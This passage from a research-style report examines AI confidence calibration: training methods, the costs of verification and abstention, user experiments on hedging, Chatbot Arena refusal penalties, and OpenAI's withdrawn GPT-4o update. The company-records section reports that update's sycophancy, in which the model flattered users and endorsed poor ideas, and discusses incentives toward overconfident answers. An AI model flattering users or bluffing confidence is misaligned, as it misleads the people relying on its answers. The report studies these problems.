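| Right-or-wrong reward, asked to analyze its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
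| RLCR, asked to analyze its uncertainty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |

The two models that analyzed their uncertainty received the same prompt in the test, so most of the difference between them comes from training. This is strong evidence that the reward affects calibration, at least in a small model. Leaving out the analysis kept most of the benefit, with token use only 23% higher than the ordinary model's.

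RLCR was about one point less accurate than ordinary training on the original task, but about two points more accurate on the other question sets. When the researchers trained a math model with RLCR after a warm-up on 500 written examples, its calibration improved, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up.

Wang, Luo and colleagues explained in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) why such training often falls short. Before this training, reasoning models almost always state one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of responses give a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards for its outputs, so a value that the model almost never states gets almost no adjustment. After RLCR, their model was 39.1 points less accurate on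 a hard math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Adding a stage of fine-tuning on examples that cover the whole range of confidence evenly reduced RLCR's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Accuracy also rose slightly. The four other training methods tested improved too, but none had an ECE below 0.17 outside mathematics.

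For an 8-billion-parameter model, RLCR took 127 GPU-hours, the added fine-tuning took 9, and generating the examples took about 147. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the whole process would cost less than $900. A leading commercial model would cost far more to train, but its developer already pays for reinforcement learning and would mainly be changing the reward.

Training a model to state its confidence can fail completely if the training examples are poorly chosen. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach the small model Gemma 3 4B to state how reliably it answered a question. He set the procedure and success criteria before collecting any evaluation data. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and he used the number of right answers to set a confidence target between 5% and 95% for each question. To avoid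 teaching the model falsehoods, he kept only questions where its most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to state high confidence on every question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

When Cacioli put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. He had not planned this second experiment, so it needs replication. The model almost always stated either 95% or 5% confidence, and was right 77% and 22% of the time, respectively. Showing users 77% and 22% instead would correct most of that error without any tradeoff. But accuracy on trivia still fell by 7.5 points, and relabeling can't recover that.

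### The price of checking an answer

If one answer costs $c$ and a judging step costs $j$, checking agreement among $k$ samples costs $kc+j$. Suppose an answer costs 1 cent and the judge half a cent. Ten samples then cost 10.5 cents. If the company checks only a share $d$ of answers, the average cost falls to

$$c + d\,\bigl[(k-1)c + j\bigr].$$

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and a probe flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The best probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* did about this well on individual details, though not on whole answers. A company that checked every flagged answer would check 70 wrong ones and 90 right ones, or 16% of the total.

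| Method | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|
| One answer with stated confidence | 1.0 cents |
| A second sample for the flagged 16%, no judge | 1.2 cents |
| A second sample for every answer, no judge | 2.0 cents |
| Ten samples and a judge for the flagged 16% | 2.5 cents |
| Ten samples and a judge for every answer | 10.5 cents |

Routing saves about three-quarters of the computation needed to check every answer, but the 30 wrong answers the probe missed reach users unchecked. Checking also delays the reply, because the product can't show an answer until the samples are ready to compare.

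Xing's argument that calibration takes too much computation therefore applies to repeatedly sampling every answer, especially with a reasoning model, but not to rescaling, probes or RLCR without the analysis step, which add little or no computation per answer.

Better confidence estimates can save money. Wang and colleagues had a small model answer math questions and forward those with low confidence to a stronger, more expensive model. They chose the confidence threshold so that accuracy would fall by at most two points compared with forwarding every question. With ordinary RLCR, the small model forwarded 46% of the questions, which saved 23% of the stronger model's tokens. With the extra fine-tuning stage, it forwarded 39% and saved 36%. These savings don't account for the cost of running the small model.

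### Answers lost to abstention

A calibrated product can answer every question and state its confidence each time, so calibration by itself doesn't reduce coverage. Coverage falls when the company makes the product decline some questions to reduce errors.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tested a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering SimpleQA questions. Whenever the probe's score passed a threshold, the system stopped writing and said "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, which is fewer than 240 correct answers per 1,000 questions. Meaningfully reducing false answers meant withholding about half of the correct ones, which would leave fewer than 120. The researchers judged this impractical for real use.

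Wang and colleagues measured how many questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate below a limit. They used half the questions to find a confidence threshold that met the limit with 95% statistical assurance, then tested it on the other half. The table shows the share of questions answered. "Perfect ranking" is a hypothetical system that always gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

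| Questions | Error limit | RLCR | RLCR after the extra fine-tuning | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% | 86.4% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 31.4% | 62.6% | 82.0% |
| Other subjects | 20% | 0% | 20.3% | 54.5% |

Halving the permitted error rate on mathematics reduced RLCR's coverage by 55 points. The perfect-ranking figures imply that the model had right answers to about 74 of every 100 math questions. With a 10% error rate allowed, RLCR would give about 28 of those right answers and withhold 46. After the extra fine-tuning, it would withhold about 18, so better discrimination recovers much of the lost coverage.

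Some of the lost coverage comes from the model's limited accuracy. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all questions and the error rate among those it answers can't exceed $r$, it can answer at most $a/(1-r)$ of them, even if it ranks its answers perfectly by confidence. On the other subjects, the model was right about 44% of the time, so with a 20% error limit it could answer at most 0.44/0.80, or 55%, of the questions. RLCR answered none of them because no confidence threshold met the limit.

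Training a model to abstain also reduces the share of questions it answers correctly, by an amount that varies a lot between models and methods. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) rewarded a model for saying "sure" when at least half of its ten samples had the same meaning as its answer, and "unsure" otherwise. They counted "unsure" as abstaining. For Llama3-8B, the share answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 61.7% on TriviaQA and from 37.1% to 21.7% on questions people had typed into Google. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell by only 0.4 points on TriviaQA. An older method, which trains on examples of "known" and "unknown" questions, cut Llama's share on TriviaQA to 26.3%.

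An and Xu also propose a score that counts the questions the original model answered correctly but the retrained one declines to answer. A company that tracked only its error rate would miss these lost correct answers.

### Keeping the repair working

A correction fitted on one kind of question can fail on another, as GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA and TriviaQA suggest. Probes have the same weakness. In tests on long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

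Fitting the correction also takes labeled answers. *Beyond the Final Layer* used 15,000 held-out examples from one question set and 12,000 from another, although a single temperature probably needs far fewer. Probes on three smaller models reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90 with 2,000 labeled long answers each. Claude labeled these answers using web search. In a check with deliberately inserted errors, it found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

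*SupportCal* proposes a way to calibrate post-trained models without labels. *The Verification Tax* proved that confidence values alone can't show whether a model is calibrated, so any label-free method needs another source of information and is only as good as that source.

A new model release may require a new correction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that even adding a chat template can make calibration worse. Probes carry over fairly well, and those trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on another model's text. However, reusing an old probe this way requires running the old model on everything the new one generates.

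A company that labels 2,000 answers in each of ten languages for each of four releases a year needs 80,000 labels, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed 50 cents each. That expense would be negligible for a large AI developer but could be significant for a small company selling a specialized assistant.

### Who pays

The model's developer can make the cheapest improvements to calibration. It can change the training reward, read the activations and rescale the token probabilities, and it can spread the cost over all its users. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't do any of this. It can ask the model to state a probability, correct that number using its own records, and pay for a second sample when an answer looks doubtful.

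The product maker also has to check calibration on the questions its own customers ask. A hospital's questions differ from those on a public test, so the product maker has to label answers to similar questions as right or wrong, then check calibration again when the developer updates the model. If the product abstains, someone on the hospital's staff has to handle the case.

The extra computation needed for better calibration is a weak reason for a developer to release a model whose stated confidence is poorly calibrated. Developers have a better reason to avoid making a model abstain, because it then answers fewer questions, especially on subjects where it is often wrong and the acceptable error rate is low. On those subjects, the company must choose between withholding many right answers and giving answers marked as uncertain, and its choice will depend partly on how users react to the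 uncertainty.

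## Experiments on how users respond to uncertainty

A company that expects users to leave when its chatbot expresses doubt has a reason to make the chatbot sound sure. Researchers have tested this expectation by asking people what they would prefer, having them rate answers, observing whether they follow the advice (reliance), and, rarely, tracking whether they keep using a product. These measures can disagree, even for the same person and the same answer.

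### Confidence in human advisers

Psychologists studied this question with human advisers long before chatbots. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought that adviser knew more. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

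To find out which of two advisers is better calibrated, a client has to compare many of their stated probabilities with the outcomes. Counting mistakes may not reveal overconfidence. If one adviser gives a 70% chance that a stock will rise and another gives 90%, both have predicted a rise, so they will be right or wrong together.

Competition makes overconfidence worse. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers tried to sell their advice, either against rivals or to a customer paired with them. Advisers were overconfident in both cases, which helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reposts a press report on Moore's research, describes a similar market in which people bought estimates of weights. Buyers could see how confident each adviser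 was, but not the estimate itself. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

Other research found a stronger penalty for errors. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were inaccurate had low credibility. They also found that people went back to relying on confidence when feedback was unavailable or costly. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in their review of this research, likewise describe the preference for overconfident advisers as established at least where people can't easily learn who was accurate. Chatbot users often can't easily learn whether an answer was accurate.

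The preference also varies between people. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. That seems reasonable, since near-certainty is more suspicious in a forecast of next year's stock prices than in arithmetic.

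### Better decisions and higher ratings

Calibrated confidence can help people much more than their ratings suggest. In an experiment in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people each solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion with a label saying the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer, and they rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4.

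The AI followed a script and gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), compared with about 26% for unaided people in a pilot study. Fregosi and colleagues counted its advice as calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which happened on eight puzzles. On seven, it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and on the other five its confidence was moderate.

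Calibrated advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points over their first answers, while miscalibrated advice raised it by only 2. Some of the harm arose because people tended to follow confident wrong answers, and some because they often rejected correct advice given with low confidence. An index of the second error (higher is worse) was 6.29 for miscalibrated advice and 0.54 for calibrated advice.

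| Advice | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 2.48 |
| Moderate confidence | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 1.87 |
| Calibrated | 2.21 |
| Miscalibrated | 2.09 |

Usefulness ratings differed by 0.61 between high- and low-confidence advice, about five times the difference between calibrated and miscalibrated advice (0.12). People rated calibrated advice slightly higher, even though nobody told them whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. But high-confidence advice averaged 2.48, although some of it was wrong, while advice with accurate confidence labels averaged 2.21. A company that chose between versions of an assistant by these ratings would probably pick one that always expressed high confidence, which would remove the signal that had helped people decide.

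The 20-point gain is probably larger than a real product could achieve. The advice that Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated is closer to perfect discrimination, since every high-confidence answer was correct and every low-confidence one was wrong. The miscalibrated advice reversed this pattern, which is worse than the usual fault of sounding sure about everything. The two kinds of advice also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the result. Each person saw both kinds in one session, so the ratings compare pieces of advice, not assistants that people had come to know.

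Exaggerated confidence can improve decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which making an AI seem more confident than it was improved users' accuracy, because people are poor at interpreting probabilities. Overstating the reliability of good advice can help if people give it too little weight, but it does harm when the advice is wrong and the user can't tell.

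### Satisfaction with abstentions

When users rate individual answers, they mark down abstentions even more than low-confidence answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 US adults each read 18 AI answers to general questions on subjects such as health, law and geography. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. The other groups saw two or four abstentions, with the remaining answers split evenly between right and wrong. For some of these groups, the abstentions read only "I'm unable to answer that question", while for others they included a reason, which was either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

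On a five-point scale, people were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then abstentions. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the wrong ones about 0.8 points less accurate, but they still preferred a wrong answer to no answer. If the raters in preference training react this way, a reward model will learn to score a wrong answer above an abstention.

Giving a reason for abstentions raised users' satisfaction with them when they were rare. With two abstentions in 18 answers, satisfaction rose from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Without a reason, a user might also mistake "I'm unable to answer" for a policy refusal.

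The experiment somewhat overstated how much abstaining lowers satisfaction, because abstentions replaced right answers as often as wrong ones. A good product would abstain mostly where it would have been wrong. However, satisfaction would have fallen even if abstentions had replaced only wrong answers. Average satisfaction was 3.38 without abstentions and 3.21 with two explained ones. The reported gap between right and wrong answers implies that a wrong answer scored about 3.0, so if both abstentions had replaced wrong answers, the average would have been about 3.26.

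But participants' final ratings of the whole system did not differ significantly between the groups, even when the AI abstained on 22% of questions. These ratings covered its warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and whether participants intended to use it again. Only the people with the strongest need for definite answers rated the system that never abstained higher, by 0.41 points. A company that collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every answer would conclude that users disliked abstention, while one that surveyed them about the product might find no problem.

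This result weakens, but doesn't refute, Xing's assumption that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that abstained on 30% of queries. The participants were paid, the median session lasted about 17 minutes, and nobody needed the answers. Someone trying to finish a tax return may be less forgiving of "I'm unable to answer."

Participants also didn't rate the AI's remaining answers as more accurate when it abstained from some questions. They were right, because half of those answers were wrong in every group. Users might trust an AI more if abstaining did make its other answers more reliable, but they would need a way to find that out.

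### The user calibration gap

Users also infer confidence from answers that contain no hedges or labels. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these inferences with the models' own confidence. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from token probabilities, which participants never saw. The user calibration gap is the difference between the participants' estimate and the model's confidence. In the paper's illustrative example, the model's confidence in its answer is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

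The 301 participants, split among several experiments, estimated how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were to be right. When they saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' confidence, and on multiple-choice questions most of the error was overconfidence. They were also poor at telling which answers were right.

| AUROC | Model's own confidence | Users' confidence |
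|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

A model can therefore have useful information about its accuracy while its readers remain not much better than chance (0.5) at judging it. Across the three models, people trusted longer explanations more but were no better at spotting errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones. A company could therefore make its chatbot seem more confident by making its explanations more thorough, without adding any expressions of certainty.

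Hedges can narrow the gap. Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident when the wording was more confident. Among the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

However, their decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants mostly didn't know enough to find a better answer, even when they knew the model's was doubtful.

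These models are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set, so a reader used to more reliable answers would tend to overestimate its accuracy. The gap may be a different size in ordinary use of current products, but the comparison shows that users don't automatically recognize when a model's internal confidence is low.

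### When a hedge improves a decision

A hedge is more useful to people who can check the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight questions right. For two groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

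| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that it was trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen to use the system again. This illustrates the commercial explanation for poor calibration, because the version that served users better appealed to them less. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's desire to use the system, but the improvement in accuracy was smaller and could have been due to chance. People's belief that the system was trustworthy barely changed in either case, so a company that measured only that belief would have missed the drop in interest.

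Because the hedges were random, they didn't show which answers were wrong. They may have helped by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%), and people searched the web more often after a hedge. The AI was also wrong half the time, so almost any reason to doubt it would have helped. People without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, did at least as well as any group that had it. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, random hedges could easily waste time or lead people away from correct answers.

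In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested that danger directly with a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept the AI's choice or step in, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time, and most participants couldn't see what it had placed. (In reviewing earlier work, Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging did not improve accuracy in Kim and colleagues' study, but the nine-point gain from first-person hedges in that study was statistically significant.)

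The researchers tried two ways of adding hedges. In one, they used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they hedged wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high, as a real product would have to. The last column of the table combines the acceptance rates, counting a decision as good if the user accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one.

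| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message and a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Same, with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

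Well-placed hedges worked about as well as letting users see the board. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty did no better than a plain description of the piece, because so many were misplaced. Of the 42 moves they marked, 13 were right. Users accepted those 13 moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% without the hedge. Poelitz and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, so it is only descriptive.

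The AI's uncertainty was almost useless on these moves. About 69% of the moves it marked as uncertain were wrong, but so were 64% of all moves. Its AUROC was 0.5, the level expected from chance. A company whose model is better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones could get considerably better results. The experiment shows why companies should check that hedges fall on wrong answers more often than chance before adding them to make a chatbot seem honest.

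The uninformative hedges in the medical experiment helped because people could look up the answer and the AI was often wrong. In the puzzle experiment, participants could decide only from what was on the screen. A product could make its hedges more useful by including what to check and where, although neither experiment tested that.

### Moderate doubt

Hedging doesn't always reduce trust or satisfaction. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people rated the AI 0.24 points less useful when it expressed moderate rather than high confidence, and 0.61 points less useful when it expressed low confidence. They were also least likely to follow the AI into an error when it expressed moderate confidence. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Radensky and colleagues of a conversational music recommender, in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most and did not encourage people to rely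 on it too much. Mistakes matter less in music, because a listener finds out within seconds whether a recommendation was good.

Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on how the presentation of uncertainty affects users. They showed 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some screenshots had no sign of reliability, while others had a confidence label, a percentage, links to sources, or sources along with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants thought sources with a confidence sentence gave them the most information for judging the answer, but rated this design only 0.16 points out of five above the lowest-rated one, a prominent bubble stating confidence. Confidence percentages scored lowest on trust, even though most interviewees had said they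 preferred percentages to words.

### After users learn the right answer

Half of the screenshots contained a serious error. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and the wrong medical one gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. People rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones, at 3.63 out of five compared with 3.78. Labeling an answer as high rather than low confidence raised its perceived accuracy by a similar amount, from 3.62 to 3.77.

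Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. The small differences in trust between the types of indicator were no longer detectable, but trust differed by nearly two standard deviations between right and wrong answers. Among participants who had seen some form of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

If the effects of discovering a right answer and discovering an error each stayed constant, and people checked both kinds of answer equally often, an assistant would need to be right about 76% of the time (1.42/(1.42 + 0.45)) to keep users' trust from falling. In practice, people don't check both equally often, and some errors are much easier to notice than others.

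Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. That may be true, but the effect was very small. High-confidence answers had also made a better impression at the start, so the larger fall may only have brought the confident chatbot level with the cautious one.

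So in this experiment, sounding confident no longer helped once people discovered an error. Sah and colleagues found much the same for human advisers, and Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did. In the market for weight estimates, however, buyers kept favoring confident advisers after seeing some of them fail. Of these settings, that market may be the most similar to the market for chatbots, where people choose among rivals and see only some of their errors.

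### Intentions and continued use

People say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users in May 2025, Warren and colleagues found that 79% considered this important for health or medical advice, 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways they checked an answer. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap between what people said and what they did. Their participants reported using the linked sources for about two-thirds of the AI's answers but clicked on a link for only about a third, though some may have counted reading the sources' titles as using them.

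The survey also found that 81% of users had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. It doesn't show whether errors drive people away, because it included only people who used chatbots at least once a month and would have missed those who had given up because of errors.

None of these experiments on AI followed the same people beyond a single session. Kim and colleagues measured people's intention to use a fictional search engine after about 20 minutes with it. A drop from 3.25 to 2.91 on that scale can't be converted into a number of canceled subscriptions. Over several months, users might get used to hedges and stop noticing them, or learn that they are reliable and come to value them. Users would also have more time to discover errors. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which people tolerated mistakes more after a history of successful interactions, so the order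 in which users get good and bad answers could also matter.

A better test would randomly assign users to a chatbot that hedges when its answers are doubtful or to one that doesn't, then compare how many in each group were still using it after six months. Researchers would also need to record how many errors each group discovered, since the effect of confidence seems to depend on that. Academics rarely have a product with enough users for such a trial, but companies that sell chatbots do.

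## Company records and market cases

Companies that sell chatbots test new versions on their users before release. OpenAI described one such test in detail because it contributed to a bad decision to update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The company withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and endorsed their poor ideas.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

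OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company also changed how the model used memory and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

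The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

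Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). Four of them said that users in a trial of a ChatGPT update preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the updated model was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Soon after the release, a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI returned to its March version, which was also somewhat sycophantic, and went no further back because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

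This case shows how commercial pressure could produce overconfidence. The company made user approval part of the training reward, measured success partly by approval and use, and gave those measurements more weight than a warning from its own staff. But the fault was flattery, which can occur without overconfidence, as when a chatbot praises a business plan without misstating any fact. A chatbot can also give a wrong date in a cold, certain tone. The case therefore doesn't show that confident false answers keep users.

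In its account, OpenAI said it had used its tests for hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". So even if OpenAI had measured a rise in confident errors, that probably would not have stopped a release in spring 2025. The company promised to treat hallucination as a reason to block a launch from then on, even when user trials looked good.

Complaints are also a weaker check on overconfidence than on flattery. Users could see the excessive praise in the answer itself and complained within two days.

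OpenAI still faced pressure to keep users after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The new model was less validating, and some users found it cold. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo included the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company watches whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. But people also returned more often to the flattering version, so return rates can't separate usefulness from other reasons for coming back.

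OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could also improve calibration, but only to the extent that users eventually discover the model's errors.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, collects user preferences on a large scale. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In a presentation on the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" and listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the laboratories that had adopted it. A high ranking is good publicity, so developers have a reason to care what voters dislike.

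Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. He labeled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. A refusal gives no real answer, while a disclaimer states a limitation and then tries to answer. Pasch separated responses that cited ethics or safety ("policy" in this table) from "technical" ones that cited a lack of ability or information.

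| Response | Share of all responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Policy disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Policy refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The 8% for policy refusals has little to do with calibration, because a model that declines to explain how to hack a computer isn't expressing doubt. Technical refusals are closer to "I don't know", although they also include cases where the model lacked a tool. In one of Pasch's examples, a model can't give the current gold price because it has no live data, a problem that web search has since largely solved. Technical disclaimers are the closest to hedges. In Pasch's example of one, a model says it can't be sure of Real Madrid's lineup but suggests a likely one based on past matches.

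Pasch also compared responses after adjusting for the models, answer length and how closely the answers matched the prompt. A technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 16. A technical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 10 points and raised the chance of losing by 11. Counting a tie as half a win, a refusal lowered a model's score by about 0.19 wins per vote and a disclaimer by about 0.10.

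These penalties translate into lost points on the site's Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose a model wins half its votes, and its developer replaces 5% of its ordinary answers with technical refusals. Its expected score drops to about 49.1%, a loss of six or seven Elo points. If it refused 30% of prompts, the abstention rate in Xing's argument, it would lose about 39 points, while with disclaimers on the same 30% it would lose about 21. These figures assume that the replaced answers were as good as the model's others. A model that declined only where it would have done badly would lose less.

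Pasch didn't check which answers were true, so the votes don't show that people prefer a false answer to an honest refusal. The other model may often have known the answer and deserved to win. Voters also choose to take part and lose nothing if they pick a wrong answer, so they may behave differently from someone who relies on a chatbot at work. The classifier was correct on about 88% of test examples, so some responses are in the wrong category.

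Technical refusals that were closer in meaning to the prompt won slightly more often, by 2.5 points for each standard deviation of similarity. Longer refusals did no better than shorter ones.

Users' dislike of refusals doesn't necessarily determine market share. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, from the London School of Economics, used votes from the same site to estimate how moderation policies affect market shares. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but had larger shares, and they also gave better answers. The study concerns policy refusals, but better answers could also make up for some abstentions.

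Data on whether people stop using a chatbot that abstains more would be much better evidence than votes. OpenAI's April trial shows that a large company can measure return rates for different versions of a model, but companies rarely publish such results, and none of the records discussed here contains retention data for different rates of abstention. Critics therefore have to infer a commercial motive from laboratory experiments on people's preferences and from product behavior, such as the drop in non-answers in NewsGuard's audits. Web search may also explain that drop.

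### Developers' published rules

If developers want their products to bluff, their published rules for model behavior don't show it. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviors, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Under that heading, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

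This ranking disagrees with benchmarks that score a wrong answer the same as no answer. But it doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected scores are

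$$\text{Confident: } 3q-2, \qquad \text{Hedged: } 1.3q-0.5, \qquad \text{No answer: } 0.$$

The model should abstain when $q$ is below about 38%, hedge between 38% and 88%, and answer plainly above that. If a confident wrong answer instead loses only 0.6 points, the ranking is the same, but a confident answer scores $1.6q-0.6$, which beats hedging whenever $q$ is above one third. The model should then never hedge, and should answer flatly whenever $q$ is above 37.5%. A company could therefore follow OpenAI's ranking and still sell a very overconfident product.

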